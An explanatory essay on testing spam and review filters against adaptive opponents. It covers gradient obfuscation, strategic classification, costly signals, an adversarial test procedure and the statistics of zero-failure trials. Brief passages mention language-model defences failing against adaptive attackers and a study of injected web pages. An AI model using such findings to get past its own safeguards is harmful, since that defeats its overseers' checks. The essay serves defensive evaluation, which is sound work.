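Authentication shows which domain a message came from, but a spammer can register a domain and authenticate its mail. Authentication is useful mainly because it lets the provider keep a record for each domain. Google tells bulk senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1%, and never to let it reach 0.3%. Adding words such as "Thursday" to a message does not stop users from reporting it. Mail from subdomains counts towards the main domain's 5,000-message threshold, and a sender who reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently.

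Language models now help to analyse the text of emails. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, reports that Google blocked 20% more spam than before by using a model it trained on spam, phishing and malware. Microsoft has also added language-model analysis to Defender for Office 365, its email security service for organisations. Wen still expected attackers to adjust and launch a second wave that holiday season.

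According to Wen, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Ramírez (2026) reports in *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* that it blocks over 100 million phishing attempts a day. If the 99.9% rate applied to phishing alone, up to 100,000 attempts would still get through for every 100 million blocked. The actual number is hard to measure because Google can count a missed message only if a user or a later check identifies it.

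### Defences that broke the test

Researchers usually test image classifiers with attacks that follow the gradient of the loss. A defence can make these attacks fail without making the classifier much harder to fool in other ways. Suppose the marketplace's scanner for recalled fryers rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth before it calculates a score. A tiny change to one pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But the score can still change a lot if many pixels cross a rounding boundary at once.

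*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on gradients that were unhelpful to an attacker, and attacks designed to account for this could get around such defences.

Other researchers then began to use five common signs of gradient obfuscation as a checklist. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that the checklist isn't conclusive, because the five signs don't cover every case. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences for language models also failed against attackers who adapted to them.

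### Choosing signals that are expensive to fake

Strategic classification treats filtering as a game in which people can spend money or effort to change how they appear. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their home. This number predicts success at school, but parents who know it counts can fill an attic with unread books.

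In the basic game, the "Jury" publishes a classifier, taking into account what each change to the "Contestant's" features would cost. The Contestant then makes a change if being accepted is worth more than the change costs. The Jury aims to classify people correctly by their original features.

Suppose a marketplace wants to give a badge to sellers with at least 40 genuine reviews. The badge is worth slightly more than £100 to each seller, and a fake review costs £5, so a seller is willing to buy up to 20. If the marketplace requires 40 reviews, sellers with only 20 genuine ones will buy the rest. If it requires 60, only sellers with at least 40 genuine reviews will get the badge, as intended. If it instead checked for the word "trusted" in the seller's description, any seller could add the word for free, so no threshold would work.

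Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when the opponent's costs have a fairly simple structure, such as a fixed price per review. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that it is probably infeasible to find even a locally optimal rule, one that no small adjustment would improve.

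They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their cost estimates reflected the income a spammer would lose by changing a message. Removing a link to malware, for example, defeats the purpose of a message written to spread it. The method beat a standard classifier even when spammers changed their messages only a little and the cost estimates were substantially wrong.

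### Who pays for the signal

The 60-review rule identifies the right sellers, but it also burdens honest ones. A seller with 40 genuine reviews has to spend £100 on fakes, earn 20 more genuine reviews, or go without the badge.

Fake reviews can also cost some sellers more than others. If a large seller pays £2 for each one and a small seller pays £10, then with £100 each, the large seller can afford 50 and the small one 10. The rule then gives the badge to a large seller with 10 genuine reviews and denies it to a small one with 49. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) cites earlier work on the social cost of such rules and their unequal effects.

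The economic theory of costly signalling suggests a better kind of signal, one that costs a dishonest sender more than an honest one. Suppose 2% of good fryers and 30% of bad ones break within two years, and a replacement costs the maker £100. A two-year warranty then costs the maker of good fryers an average of £2 per fryer and the maker of bad ones £30. If buyers will pay £15 more for a fryer with a warranty, only the maker of good fryers gains by offering one. A seller who plans to disappear before any claims arrive can still offer a warranty without paying for replacements, so a marketplace might have to hold a deposit.

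Gmail's limit on complaints works similarly. A shop can stay below it by sending mail that its customers want, whereas a spammer would have to stop sending spam. Honest senders can still have bad luck, since five complaints from 5,000 recipients make 0.1%.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proposes the risk of an audit as another way to influence behaviour. In the badge example, a 10% chance of a £600 fine would cost a cheating seller £60 on average. That leaves about £40 to spend on fakes, enough for eight instead of 20. The marketplace could then lower its threshold from 60 reviews to 48, so fewer honest sellers would miss out. Honest sellers would lose only some time to audits, provided the auditors rarely mistook genuine reviews for fakes.

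The basic game also leaves out real improvement. If a maker fits a fryer with a quieter fan to qualify for a "quiet" badge, the new fryer deserves the badge even though the original didn't. Developers therefore need to ask whether a change improves the product or only its score.

### A test procedure

A test of a filter should give the opponent a realistic chance to respond:

1. **State what the opponent wants, knows and can afford.** For a spam filter, this includes how many test messages a spammer can send and how many words they can add. Lowd and Meek suggest that 100,000 test messages would be a reasonable expense for a spammer who wants to reach 10 million people, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.
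2. **Let testers adapt.** Give them the filter and the stated budget, and let them change their attack after each result. Report how their success grows with effort. Count an altered message as a success only if it still serves its purpose, since spam without its link may be harmless.
3. **Hold out whole types of attack.** New examples of a familiar type are too easy, as the ad detectors that missed more advertisements after a change of style showed. Glenski, Ayton and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deception Detection Model Robustness To Linguistic Variation*, found that changing characters fooled classifiers of deceptive news more effectively than changing words. A test that only replaced words would have made those classifiers look too robust.
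4. **Measure the harm to clean input.** Use new data and the same threshold as in the attack test, because false alarms may be more common on new data than on the data used to set the threshold, as they were for Zhou and colleagues. Check small senders and unusual but honest messages separately.
5. **Retest after release.** Repeat the adaptive test at regular intervals and after every update. Have people check a random sample of the messages that the filter accepted, because users don't report a scam that they haven't recognised.

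### What no failures in 300 trials means

Suppose testers send 300 spam messages and the filter catches them all. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. For p = 1%, that is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049.

A filter that misses one message in a hundred would therefore still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. With 95% confidence, the test can rule out only failure rates above about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, a spammer who sends a million messages would get about 10,000 through. In general, the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

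Rewording a few messages to make 300 doesn't provide 300 independent trials. If the 300 messages are five versions of each of 60 originals, and the versions of each original always pass or fail together, the test has only 60 independent trials and the limit rises to about 4.9%. Zhou and colleagues avoided this mistake by treating each question, rather than each injected page, as an independent unit when they calculated the uncertainty of their results.

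Even a correctly calculated limit applies only while messages come from the same mix as those in the test. If the filter misses 1% of that mix, a spammer who tries 300 different messages has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that gets through. The spammer can then send a million copies of it, and nearly all may arrive if the provider hasn't updated the filter. If the spammer switches to a type of message that the testers never tried, the filter's 300 successes in the test set no limit on how often that type will get through.
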